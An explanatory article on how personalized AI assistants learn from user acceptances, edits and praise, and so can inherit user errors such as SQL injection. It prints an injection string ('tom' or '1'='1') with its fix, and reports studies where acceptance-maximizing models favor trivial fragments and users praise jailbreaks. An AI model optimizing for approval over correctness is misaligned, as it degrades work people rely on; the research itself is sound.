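# How personalized AI assistants pick up their users' habits and mistakes

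## How does an assistant learn from the person who uses it?

A personalized AI assistant is a program that adapts its answers to one person, using what that person has said and done before. Most run on a language model, a large mathematical function that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program writes emails, summaries and computer code by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers set the numbers inside the function, called weights, by training the model on huge amounts of text. The assistant's behavior for a particular user depends on those weights and on the text in its input.

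People don't have to repeat themselves to an assistant that adapts to them. But the assistant has to infer what a person wants from how that person works, so it may learn their mistakes too.

Take a programmer who is building a website where customers look up their account balance. The site has to send the database a query, a request in the language SQL, with the customer's name in it. She writes the query as she always has, by joining strings (pieces of text):

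```
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

If a customer types `tom`, the database looks up Tom. If an attacker types `tom' or '1'='1`, the first quotation mark closes the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. Because '1' always equals '1', the condition is now true for every row, and the attacker gets every customer's balance. This is called SQL injection. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, tells developers to stop building queries this way and recommends prepared statements. In a prepared statement, the programmer puts a question mark where the name belongs and passes the name separately, so the database searches for a customer literally called `tom' or '1'='1` and finds no match. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI give the same advice in CISA's *Secure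 by Design Alert* (2024). The bad habit is common, and CISA (2024) noted that manufacturers still ship products with the flaw after two decades of documentation.

Suppose the programmer gets an assistant. In the first week it suggests a prepared statement, but she deletes it and types her own line, mostly to match the rest of her file. This happens a few more times. By the third week the assistant offers the joined string first. She accepts it, her tests pass because none of them simulates an attack, and the log records another suggestion accepted without edits.

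Her *practice* is what she regularly does, which here differs from what she would want on reflection. She would probably want a query that nobody can break into, and would likely rewrite the line if she saw the attack. An *expert standard* is a criterion of good work that does not depend on her, such as OWASP's rule or a test that feeds the attack string to the site. Here her reflective wish agrees with the standard, and her practice departs from both. The wish and the standard won't always agree, since she might know the rule and decide to ignore it for a script that she runs once on her own laptop with no outside input.

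Many of her habits are harmless. She writes SQL keywords in capitals and calls the variable `query` instead of `q`, and neither choice affects how well the program works. A *style preference* is a choice among outputs that are all correct for the task, and an assistant that picks it up is doing its job. An *inherited mistake* is an error that the assistant makes because it learned it from its user. The two can look alike. Even joining strings is sometimes right, because a prepared statement cannot take a table name as a value. OWASP allows a program to insert the name directly if it comes from a fixed list of permitted names.

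### Memory and weights

An assistant can adapt by either of two routes. It can change what goes into the model, or it can change the model.

An assistant can learn from its user first through *memory*, which means adding stored notes or past conversations to the model's input without changing the model's weights. In the simplest version, the assistant saves a note such as "writes SQL queries as plain joined strings" and puts it above the programmer's next request for database code. Because the model predicts each word from the text in its input, the note makes it more likely to write the new query as a joined string.

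Systems differ in where their notes about a user come from. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a language model write them. When a user edited a draft, the model wrote down a preference that would explain the change. For later drafts, the system looked up the notes from the most similar past tasks. The researchers left the model's weights unchanged because training a large model separately for millions of users is expensive, and because changing the weights after developers have tested a model for safety can invalidate the results. Users can also read the notes and correct them.

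The second route is *per-user fine-tuning*, which means changing a model's weights with one user's data. *Aplaud* (2026), a paper on predicting how individuals answer surveys, divides these methods into those that train a complete model for every user and those that add a small module per user. The module is often a LoRA *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay frozen. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 LoRA adapter adds to it the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together, the thin tables hold about 65,500 numbers, 256 times fewer than the original. A provider can store one adapter per customer and load it when the customer signs in.

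*Latent Personal Memory* (2026) warns that even these small changes may degrade a model's general reasoning. It proposes a middle option that keeps the model fixed and gives it extra input from a compact matrix of numbers for each user, instead of from written notes. The programmer can find and delete a line about joined strings in written notes, but she can't do that in an adapter, which contains only thousands of slightly shifted numbers.

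To test whether an assistant picked up a mistake from its user, researchers need a fixed point of comparison, usually the *reference model*, which is the model before personalization. Models learn to code from public code, some of which builds SQL queries by joining strings, so an unsafe suggestion may not come from the user's data. If the reference model writes a prepared statement and the personalized model joins strings for the same request and file, the user's data is the likely cause. Developers can also build the comparison into training with a *KL penalty*, a term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model.

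### What counts as feedback

Few people rate an assistant's answers, so much of its learning relies on *implicit feedback*, which is evidence about a response that comes from what the user does next.

| Signal | In the query example | What the user is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | She presses the key that keeps the suggestion, or leaves it in the file unedited | Get on with the work |
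| Edit | She replaces the prepared statement with her own line | Get the code she wants |
| Correction in words | She writes "just use a plain string here" | Put the assistant right |
| Rephrased request | She asks again, adding "in one line" | Get a better answer |
| Silence | She closes the chat or goes on to another file | Anyone's guess |

Only the correction in words is clearly feedback to the assistant. The programmer produces the other signals in the course of her work, and software can record them whether or not she thinks of them as feedback. Some systems learn from much more than the signals in the table. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built a desktop assistant, described in *Deep Personalization*, that watches the user's screen. It counts engaging with an offer of help as approval and dismissing one as rejection. If the user repeats the same operation by hand, it treats this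 as a sign that it should have offered help earlier.

An edit gives the assistant more information than an acceptance does, because it includes the replacement text. Gao and colleagues define the *edit cost* as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the assistant's response into the user's final version, and their system tries to minimize the total over all rounds. For example, deleting two tokens and replacing a third gives an edit cost of 3. By this measure, the assistant's score improves as it adopts the programmer's mistake, because the prepared statement she rewrites has an edit cost of perhaps twenty, while the joined string she leaves alone has an edit cost of zero.

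Users often give feedback in words, but it can be hard to interpret. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the first in 109 real conversations with chatbots. They sorted feedback into praise, rephrasing, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, and asking for something missing. In the conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot use, 30 of 34 second turns contained feedback, compared with 43 of 74 in those from LMSYS, a site where people go to compare models. Praise was rare and didn't always indicate a good response, since some users praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was used to sort the turns automatically, it chose the right category for only about half of them.

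Researchers disagree most about how to interpret a user's silence. Gao and colleagues treat a response that the user does not edit as identical to what the user wanted. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns on the job, treats silence as no clear verdict. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the user's next message, so they had to drop the conversations that ended after a single answer, about 6,000 of some 20,000. Only the first approach would count a programmer's silence about a joined string as approval, so an assistant's exposure to its user's mistakes depends partly on which approach its developers choose.

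### What the main products do

Commercial assistants mostly learn from their users through memory that persists between sessions. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude adopted it quickly, and the companies' own pages describe how it works as of the second half of 2026.

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. When the memory feature launched in April 2024, it mostly saved what users told it to remember, but this changed in stages. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process that goes through many conversations and writes up what seems relevant without being asked. It can pick up preferences that the user has never stated.

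Anthropic turns Claude's memory on by default for individual plans and leaves it off for team and enterprise plans until an owner enables it. Claude saves notes by topic during the chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists "Technical preferences and coding style" among the things Claude remembers, so Claude could easily save a user's habit of joining strings.

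Gemini's version is an optional beta. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini checks whether past chats, the user's instructions or information from connected Google apps would help with a prompt, and uses them if so. As of August 2026, Google did not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. A user can switch it off for a single chat, but Google's help pages say that Gemini can still save that chat and use it to personalize another.

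All three companies let users view and correct at least part of what the assistant remembers. None of them says these features train separate weights for each person.

Coding tools do change their models' weights in response to what users do, but the changes apply to everyone at once. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained its Copilot models on data from users of its individual plans unless they opt out. The data can include suggestions the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names, how the user navigates a project, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company behind the code editor Cursor goes further and makes users' reactions the goal of training. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company rewards the model for suggestions that users accept and penalizes it for those they reject, in a system that handles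 over 400 million requests a day.

### One user or all of them

An assistant that learns from one user is exposed to different mistakes than one that learns from all users' pooled data. Suppose one programmer in ten builds SQL queries by joining strings, which is unsafe, and the other nine use prepared statements. Most reactions in the pooled data favour the safe version, but every reaction in the first programmer's own data favours the unsafe one. Pooling therefore dilutes errors peculiar to a few people. It does much less against errors that most people share, and SQL injection has lasted long enough to suggest that some bad habits are widespread.

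Many systems combine data from the individual user with data from many others. A new user has no history, so the assistant starts from a *population prior*, which is what its developers assume about a new user based on data from many others. The user's own data then gradually gains influence. A product can also use the two kinds of learning side by side. ChatGPT's memory serves one account, while a separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", controls whether OpenAI may use a personal account's chats and memories to improve its models. Similarly, 9to5Google reported that Gemini does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library but does train on some prompts and responses.

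Nearly all the large studies of real people pool data from many users, including those by GitHub, Cursor, and Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also tried training on the feedback they found, which helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues had more success with 14,000 real conversations. All four of the models they trained improved on a standard test of how well a model answers general requests, one of them from 49.3% to 51.9%. The same team used simulated users when they adapted a model to individuals.

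Studies of how assistants learn from individual users usually simulate the user. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the user, with instructions to prefer, for example, bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a casual tone for comments on a colleague's paper. These were deliberately style preferences, so the simulated user had no bad habits to pass on. Shao and colleagues studied ten real people over a week and tried adapting the assistant in two ways, with notes in the prompt and with a LoRA adapter. The assistant got much better at judging when to step in, and a score that combines missed and unwanted offers of help rose from 0.199 to 0.515, out of a maximum of 1. But it was learning when each person wanted help, so the study leaves open whether an assistant that learns how a person works will also copy their errors.

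Assistants may soon be tailored to whole companies, a middle ground between learning from one user and learning from everybody. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor its coding agent to particular organizations. If everyone at our programmer's firm joins strings, pooling within the firm would not dilute the habit.

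## What does an accepted or unedited suggestion show about its quality?

When our programmer keeps a joined string, an assistant that counts acceptance as approval treats this as evidence that the suggestion was good. This is reasonable if she keeps good suggestions more often than bad ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often, and we can calculate it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

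Suppose that 70% of an assistant's suggestions are correct, and that a user accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 suggestions, she accepts 63 of the 70 correct ones and 18 of the 30 wrong ones. The probability that an accepted suggestion is correct is therefore

```
(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.63 / 0.81 ≈ 78%
```

It was 70% before she accepted, so her acceptance is evidence, but fairly weak evidence.

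Now suppose the suggestion involves something she misunderstands, such as how to put a customer's name into a query. Correct suggestions look odd to her, so she accepts only 40% of them, but she accepts 95% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 suggestions, she accepts an average of 28 correct ones and 28.5 wrong ones. Only about half of the suggestions she accepts are correct, so her acceptance should make the assistant less confident in a suggestion. Her rejections are even more misleading, because about 97% of the suggestions she rejects are correct.

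These numbers are made up, but what an acceptance shows about a suggestion's quality depends only on the ratio between the two acceptance rates. In the first case the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, and acceptance counts in the suggestion's favor. In the second it is 40/95, or about 0.4, and acceptance counts against it. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied two weeks of logs from 535 people at Microsoft who programmed with GitHub Copilot. The programmers accepted only about one in five of the 168,807 suggestions they saw. If they accepted 22% of the correct suggestions and 15% of the wrong ones, an acceptance would mean about as much as in the first example, despite the low overall rate. But such logs show only the overall rate. To find the two separate rates, someone has to check which suggestions were correct.

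Researchers have done some of this checking for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that a maintainer accepts or rejects. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI-written pull requests that maintainers handled without comment. For OpenAI's Codex agent, 29.8% of the accepted pull requests increased the number of quality issues in the code, compared with 46.6% of the rejected ones. That gap is much smaller than in the first made-up example, where 22% of accepted and 63% of rejected suggestions are wrong. Across all the agents, the paper concluded that quality issues did not predict which pull requests maintainers would accept.

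### Why people leave errors in place

Users often accept a faulty suggestion because they don't notice the error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand and planted errors. Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules for what counts as a valid figure. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so a record of how long they hesitated would not have revealed the errors. Checking was their only task, so a programmer who is also trying to finish a website may miss more.

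Doctors who use AI to draft their notes also miss some errors, although their checking catches many. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch because the doctor has to notice that something is missing. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians found invented content in 11.5% of the 356 notes they evaluated. In a separate count of 960 notes, they left 14.9% unedited. Because these were different sets of notes, the figures don't show what share of unedited notes contained errors. The average share of the AI's words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which suggests that light editing can depend as much on the doctor as on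 the quality of the draft.

In a small study of emergency-room notes, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from this draft removed the passage, but the least experienced one left it in the final record. An assistant that learned from that physician alone would have counted the false passage as approved.

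A user can also notice an error and decide that it isn't worth fixing. Beck and colleagues tested this by requiring a random half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants flagged fewer errors, but they also flagged fewer correct figures by mistake, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Physicians may spend longer editing an AI reply to a patient than they would need to write one, according to researchers who analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

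*Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, asked 141 users of AI note-takers about errors. 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of their documentation, and 16% said they correct 10% or less of their documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. A busy doctor may be right to leave a harmless error uncorrected, but an assistant that treats unedited notes as approved will still learn the error.

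Some people rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its strength varies by task, interface and accountability. Beck and colleagues had surveyed some of their participants about AI a week before the task. Those who viewed AI favorably left more errors uncorrected, and the skeptics were more accurate. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor three wrong suggestions at the start made a clear difference.

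Trust may also grow with use. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, found that participants kept 39% of suggested code lines unedited in the first task, 58% in the second and 66% in the third. The paper suggests that participants became more confident in the tool, but the tasks differed, so the later suggestions may have been better. Distrust can lead people to edit more, even when the suggestion is good. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that the number of edits experts made to a scientific text depended on whether they thought an AI or a person had written it.

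Other errors show up only after the user has accepted the suggestion. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 4.5% of the merged pull requests written by coding agents needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human work. The information available at the time of the merge barely differed between those that needed a fix and those that didn't. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports results more favorable to the agents. Across 26,283 merged pull requests, developers later undid Codex's changes about half as often as human ones and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, while the rates for three other agents were no different from the human rate. AI code therefore doesn't always fail more often than human code, but an assistant that learns at the moment of acceptance misses the failures that do occur unless someone connects the later fix to the original suggestion.

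Passing tests don't always show that accepted code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agent-written fixes for slow software and found that most of the tests merged with them also passed on the unfixed code. Passing such a test isn't evidence that the fix works, just as our programmer's passing tests don't rule out SQL injection. Some errors then stay in the code for a long time. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counted more than 100,000 AI-introduced issues that remained in the latest versions of projects in February 2026, although AI also removed more minor design flaws than it added.

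Finally, the user may hold the same false belief that the wrong suggestion expresses. One table in Beck and colleagues' experiment comes close to this. The AI's figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing about two different methods of counting emissions from purchased energy. Only 21% of participants accepted it, whereas they accepted about 69% of the figures that broke the rules. If 70% of suggestions are correct, as assumed earlier, then at these rates acceptance would lower the probability that a suggestion is correct to about 42%. This is only a rough illustration because the rates come from different tables, but it makes the second made-up example plausible.

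Shared habits can hide omissions in the same way. The emergency-room drafts left out an item in six cases. When the same physicians wrote notes for those cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left it out too. The researchers took this to mean that the items weren't very important. That may be right, but a doctor who never records something is also unlikely to notice when a draft leaves it out.

### How the log decides what counts as a rejection

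Developers have to turn this behavior into labels before a model can learn from it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open version of the method Cursor uses to train on its users' reactions. The editor reports a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore reports a rejection even when the programmer has only looked away to answer the phone.

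A programmer who likes a suggestion may type it out by hand instead of accepting it directly. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) found that students did this surprisingly often, and recorded 71 cases of this "slow acceptance". In 53 of them, the student finished typing the suggestion and then immediately changed it. A label of accepted or rejected can't show that the student found the suggestion useful but also saw something wrong with it.

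Other teams define rejection differently. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a suggestion as cancelled only if the user presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, not if the user just types past it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats rejections within 0.3 seconds separately, since nobody can read a suggestion that fast.

The choice matters most for rejections. Suppose the user from the first example looks at only one suggestion in four. She now accepts 22.5% of correct suggestions and 15% of wrong ones, so the ratio is still 1.5 and an acceptance is as strong evidence of correctness as before. But RLinf's rule also records a rejection for every suggestion she never looked at. When she looked at every suggestion, a rejection lowered the probability of correctness from 70% to 37%. Now a rejection lowers that probability only to 68%, so it is very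 weak evidence that the suggestion was wrong.

Unused drafts are also a poor measure of quality in hospitals. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health workers in New York used 19.4% of the replies that an AI drafted for them. But the system drafted a reply to every message, and 80% of the messages got no response. Counting every unused draft as a bad one would therefore mostly count messages that didn't need an answer.

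A developer can predict acceptance fairly well from the user's situation. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers go back over 1,096 suggestions and label what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking about their code or checking documentation. With these labels, a model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time, up from 62% without them. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) describe a filter that used typing speed and other editor activity, but not the code itself, to hold back suggestions when the programmer seemed unlikely to want one. Acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2% over four months. The filter may well have spared programmers some interruptions, but it did not make the code in any suggestion more correct.

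An assistant that tries to maximize acceptance may make its suggestions worse. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict which suggestions programmers accept, then used it to rank correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut off at every possible point. Ideally, the complete solution would have ranked highest. But when the prompt already contained at least a line of the solution, the top-ranked version for over 60 of the problems ended within the first fifth of the text, and for at least 40 it was only the first token. Short fragments contain less that could be wrong, so people accept them more readily. The researchers note that the model's preference for them may partly reflect the suggestions Copilot happened to show at the time.

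The RLinf team did not have enough users to test whether training on real acceptances improves a model, so it used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to grade the completions instead. The trained model's average grade rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10.

### Praise, preference and actual help

Written praise takes more effort than a key press, but it doesn't always show that an answer was good. Liu and colleagues sampled thousands of user messages from the two collections of chatbot conversations and scored them for toxicity. The messages whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the LMSYS conversations they were also the worst written, and many were attempts to jailbreak the model (get it to break its safety rules), which users praised to encourage it. In WildChat, though, the messages that led to praise had the highest average quality, so users there may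 have been praising good answers to demanding questions.

The researchers then trained two small models on the feedback in several ways. Here are the results for one of them, Vicuna-7B, trained on feedback from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for testing, while WildBench uses longer requests from real users.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
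| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticized ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| A stronger model's new answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Its new answers to requests where users complained | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, but taking the complaint into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Simply following praise and criticism had almost no effect on the model's performance on the short questions in MT-Bench and made it worse on the long ones in WildBench. Using the content of the complaints gave the best score on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench, where it did worse than ignoring that content for both models and both collections. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear, detailed instructions less closely. Most of the improvement elsewhere probably came from GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model that wrote the new answers.

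Even when people choose sincerely and carefully, they may not prefer what helps them. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 126 people and 300 math and trivia questions. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each question, and users picked the one they thought would help them answer faster and more accurately. They then received one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, and had up to three minutes to follow it using a calculator or web search. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts. The researchers combined accuracy and speed into one score for each plan, using a method from educational testing that adjusts for the skill of the people who received it.

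People usually did better with a plan than without one. But the plan that most users preferred was the more helpful of the two for only 52% of the math questions and 56% of the trivia questions. Choosing at random would get 50%, and with 300 questions the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4o, asked to choose for the users, did somewhat better on math (59%) and about the same on trivia (56%).

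A majority vote can't show whether each person picks well for themselves, but the researchers could check this because they randomly gave users either the plan they had picked or the other one. Users were about as accurate and about as fast either way. Even an assistant that had learned each user's taste in plans perfectly would apparently not have helped them answer more questions.

Part of the explanation is that users judged plans by appearance. They preferred plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. These features explained some of the variation in users' preferences but almost none of the variation in how much the plans helped. The researchers also read all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. Some plans had flaws that appeared only in use. One used a single search to find the country where the Auckland Aces' sport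 originated, and the search sent a user to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer.

Familiar methods also misled people. One question gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games and asked for her average number of three-pointers. Most users preferred the plan that worked with season totals and divided at the end, but only 30% of those who followed it were right on the first try. Everyone who used the other plan, which worked per game from the start, got it right. Our programmer has a larger version of this problem, since a method can feel right to her because she knows it.

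The study is limited because its questions all had known answers and users stated their preferences before they tried the plans. Someone who keeps a suggestion after working with it for a week has had more chance to find its flaws. Balepur and colleagues also warn that an assistant built only around measured helpfulness could become paternalistic, and they think it should still present its help in a way that people like.

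### When averaging helps

Defenders of acceptance as a signal usually argue that acceptances are plentiful and easy to collect, and that even a weak signal is useful in bulk. This argument has a lot of merit. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that only 1–3% of users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users also sometimes know things about the task that no model does, and an assistant that ignored their reactions would lose that knowledge.

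Chang and colleagues show that developers can learn about users' preferences from how they read a chatbot's answers. They recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 online workers who asked chatbots 1,336 questions. A model using only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55% of the time. Adding the workers' reading behavior raised this to 64%, mostly because people spend longer on an answer they like and read more of it. The researchers then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. The models' answers improved by 0.12 points on a 10-point scale when the predictions used only text, and by 0.35 when they also used mouse movements. However, a GPT model did most of the grading, and the workers asked about topics they didn't know well. The mouse movements helped predict which answers people liked, whether or not those answers were correct.

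Averaging works when one person's errors are unrelated to another's. Suppose an assistant shows a correct and a wrong version of a query to 100 users each, who all behave like the user in the first example. The correct version gets about 90 acceptances and the wrong one about 60. Chance usually moves these counts by only three to five, so the assistant will almost certainly favor the correct version, even though each acceptance was weak evidence.

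Suppose some users share the false belief from the second example, and accept the correct version 40% of the time and the wrong one 95% of the time. The correct version still has the higher overall acceptance rate as long as these users make up less than about 35% of all users. Above that share, the wrong version has the higher rate, and more data only makes the result look more certain.

The assistant itself can also keep users' judgments from being independent. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people labeling data make fairly random errors when they work alone and more systematic ones when they start from a machine's suggestions. If thousands of programmers see the same plausible but wrong line, many of them will miss the same flaw.

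An assistant that learns from one person has no other users to average over. More data can cancel out her random slips, such as pressing Tab by accident or rushing before a deadline, but not a belief that she brings to every query. If the assistant offers her the joined string and the prepared statement 100 times each, she'll accept the joined string about 95 times and the prepared statement about 40 times. The assistant will then learn, with great confidence, to write the joined string.

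## How do a user's edits and corrections change the assistant?

When our programmer replaces a prepared statement with a joined string, the software can record both versions. Developers can then have a language model write down why she made the change, train the assistant on her version, or wait for her next message and train on that. Any of these methods can pass her mistake to the assistant, though at different points.

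### Turning edits into notes

Gao and colleagues, whose system writes notes about a user's preferences, call their general framework PRELUDE and the algorithm that carries it out CIPHER. For each new task, CIPHER goes through these steps:

1. It converts the task into a list of numbers that represents its content, and finds the most similar past tasks (one or five in the experiments).
2. A language model merges the notes from those tasks into one.
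3. The assistant writes a response, with an instruction in its prompt to follow the merged note.
4. The user edits the response, or leaves it alone.
5. If the edit cost is above a small threshold, the language model writes a new note that explains the edit. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the note it has just used.
6. CIPHER stores the note with the new task.

The programmer's mistake enters at step 5. Her edit could be explained by "prefers joined strings in SQL queries", "likes new code to match the rest of the file" or "prefers shorter code". The first note would carry the mistake into every project, the second only into files that already contain joined strings. CIPHER prompts the language model only for a preference, so the output is unlikely to identify her edit as an error. PRELUDE assumes that a hidden preference drives all of a user's edits, although its paper notes that people also edit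 to make a response more correct.

Once CIPHER has a note about joined strings, step 6 copies it to new tasks. If the programmer next asks for a query that finds orders by email address, CIPHER retrieves the note and the assistant writes a joined string. If she doesn't edit it, CIPHER stores a second copy of the note with the new task. After ten such tasks it has ten copies, and most requests for database code will retrieve at least one. Gao and colleagues had a good reason for this rule, because a language model asked to explain an edit that never happened would infer that the user had no preference. But the rule also treats every unedited response as confirmation of the note used to write it.

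Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 tasks, with GPT-4 acting as the user. The best versions cut the total amount of editing by nearly a third for summaries (from about 48,300 tokens to 33,000) and by nearly three quarters for emails (from 31,100 to 8,400). Systems that kept a single note for all kinds of documents did worse on summaries than a system that learned nothing, because they applied preferences for one kind of document to others.

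CIPHER sometimes made this error too. The simulated user wanted summaries of scientific abstracts to read like tweets, and bullet points only for Wikipedia articles. Yet all three of CIPHER's notes on abstracts printed in the paper, from rounds 20, 111 and 193, mention bullet points. If a wrong detail can persist even when the user objects to it, a detail that the user likes should last at least as long.

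GPT-4 had only style preferences, so this did not test what happens when a user is mistaken. In a small follow-up, three people edited the outputs by hand, but they followed preferences the researchers had assigned. Correcting the notes would help a user whose assistant had misunderstood them, but our programmer would agree with the note "prefers joined strings in SQL queries" and so would not correct it.

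### Training on the edited version

Developers can also use edits to change the model's weights. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model to imitate the edited text, to favor it over the original, or to minimize the amount of editing needed.

To compare them, suppose the reference model answers a request for a query with a prepared statement 90% of the time and a joined string 10% of the time. The programmer turns 95% of the prepared statements into joined strings and 5% of the joined strings into prepared statements. Either change edits 20 tokens. Below, x is her request, y is the assistant's draft and y' is her final version. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to y, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability.

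**Imitate the edited text.** Training adjusts the weights to

```
maximize the average of  log π(y'|x)
```

The model initially gives her joined string a probability of 0.1, which has a logarithm of −2.3. Training pushes the logarithm up toward 0, its value at a probability of 1. The draft y is not in the formula, so the model learns the same thing as if she had written the query from scratch. With enough data, it reproduces the mix of queries her editing produces. She ends up with a joined string 95% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95), so the model will write one 95% of the time.

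**Prefer the edited text to the original.** This method, called direct preference optimization or DPO, treats her edit as a vote for y' over y:

```
maximize the average of
log σ( β log[π(y'|x) / π_ref(y'|x)] − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] )
```

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale (1 here). Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and σ gives 0.5. If training raises the probability of the joined string to 50% and lowers that of the prepared statement to 50%, σ gives 0.9. The model scores better both by making her version more likely and by making the original less likely, so it learns to avoid the safe query.

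**Minimize the edit cost.** Here the developers first train a separate model, f, to predict how much she will edit each response, by minimizing the squared error (f(x,y) − c)², where c is the actual edit cost. They then train the assistant by reinforcement learning, which means letting it try responses and adjusting it toward those that score well:

```
minimize the average of  f(x,y) + β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]
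```

The second term is the KL penalty, now weighted by β. The cost model should learn that a prepared statement leads to 19 tokens of edits on average (0.95 × 20) and a joined string to 1 (0.05 × 20). The assistant never trains directly on her text, but it still learns that prepared statements lead to more edits.

All three methods therefore learn an error that the user adds. They differ more on errors that were in the draft already, as the formulas imply:

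| What the user does | Imitate | Prefer | Minimize cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces correct work with a mistake | Learns the mistake | Learns the mistake | Learns to avoid the correct version |
| Fixes the tone but overlooks an error | Learns the error along with the tone | Mostly learns the tone, since both versions contain the error | Learns that the tone was costly and the error was free |
| Leaves a faulty draft unedited | Learns the fault | Learns nothing, since the two versions are identical | Learns that the draft was free |

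Misra and colleagues ran an experiment relevant to the second row. They trained an assistant on edits by a simulated user with the style preferences from Gao and colleagues' study. A thorough version of this user applied every preference in each edit, while a partial version applied only some and left the rest of the draft unchanged. They then tested the assistant with the thorough user on 200 tasks. The numbers below are average edit costs as a share of response length, so lower is better.

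| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitate and prefer together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

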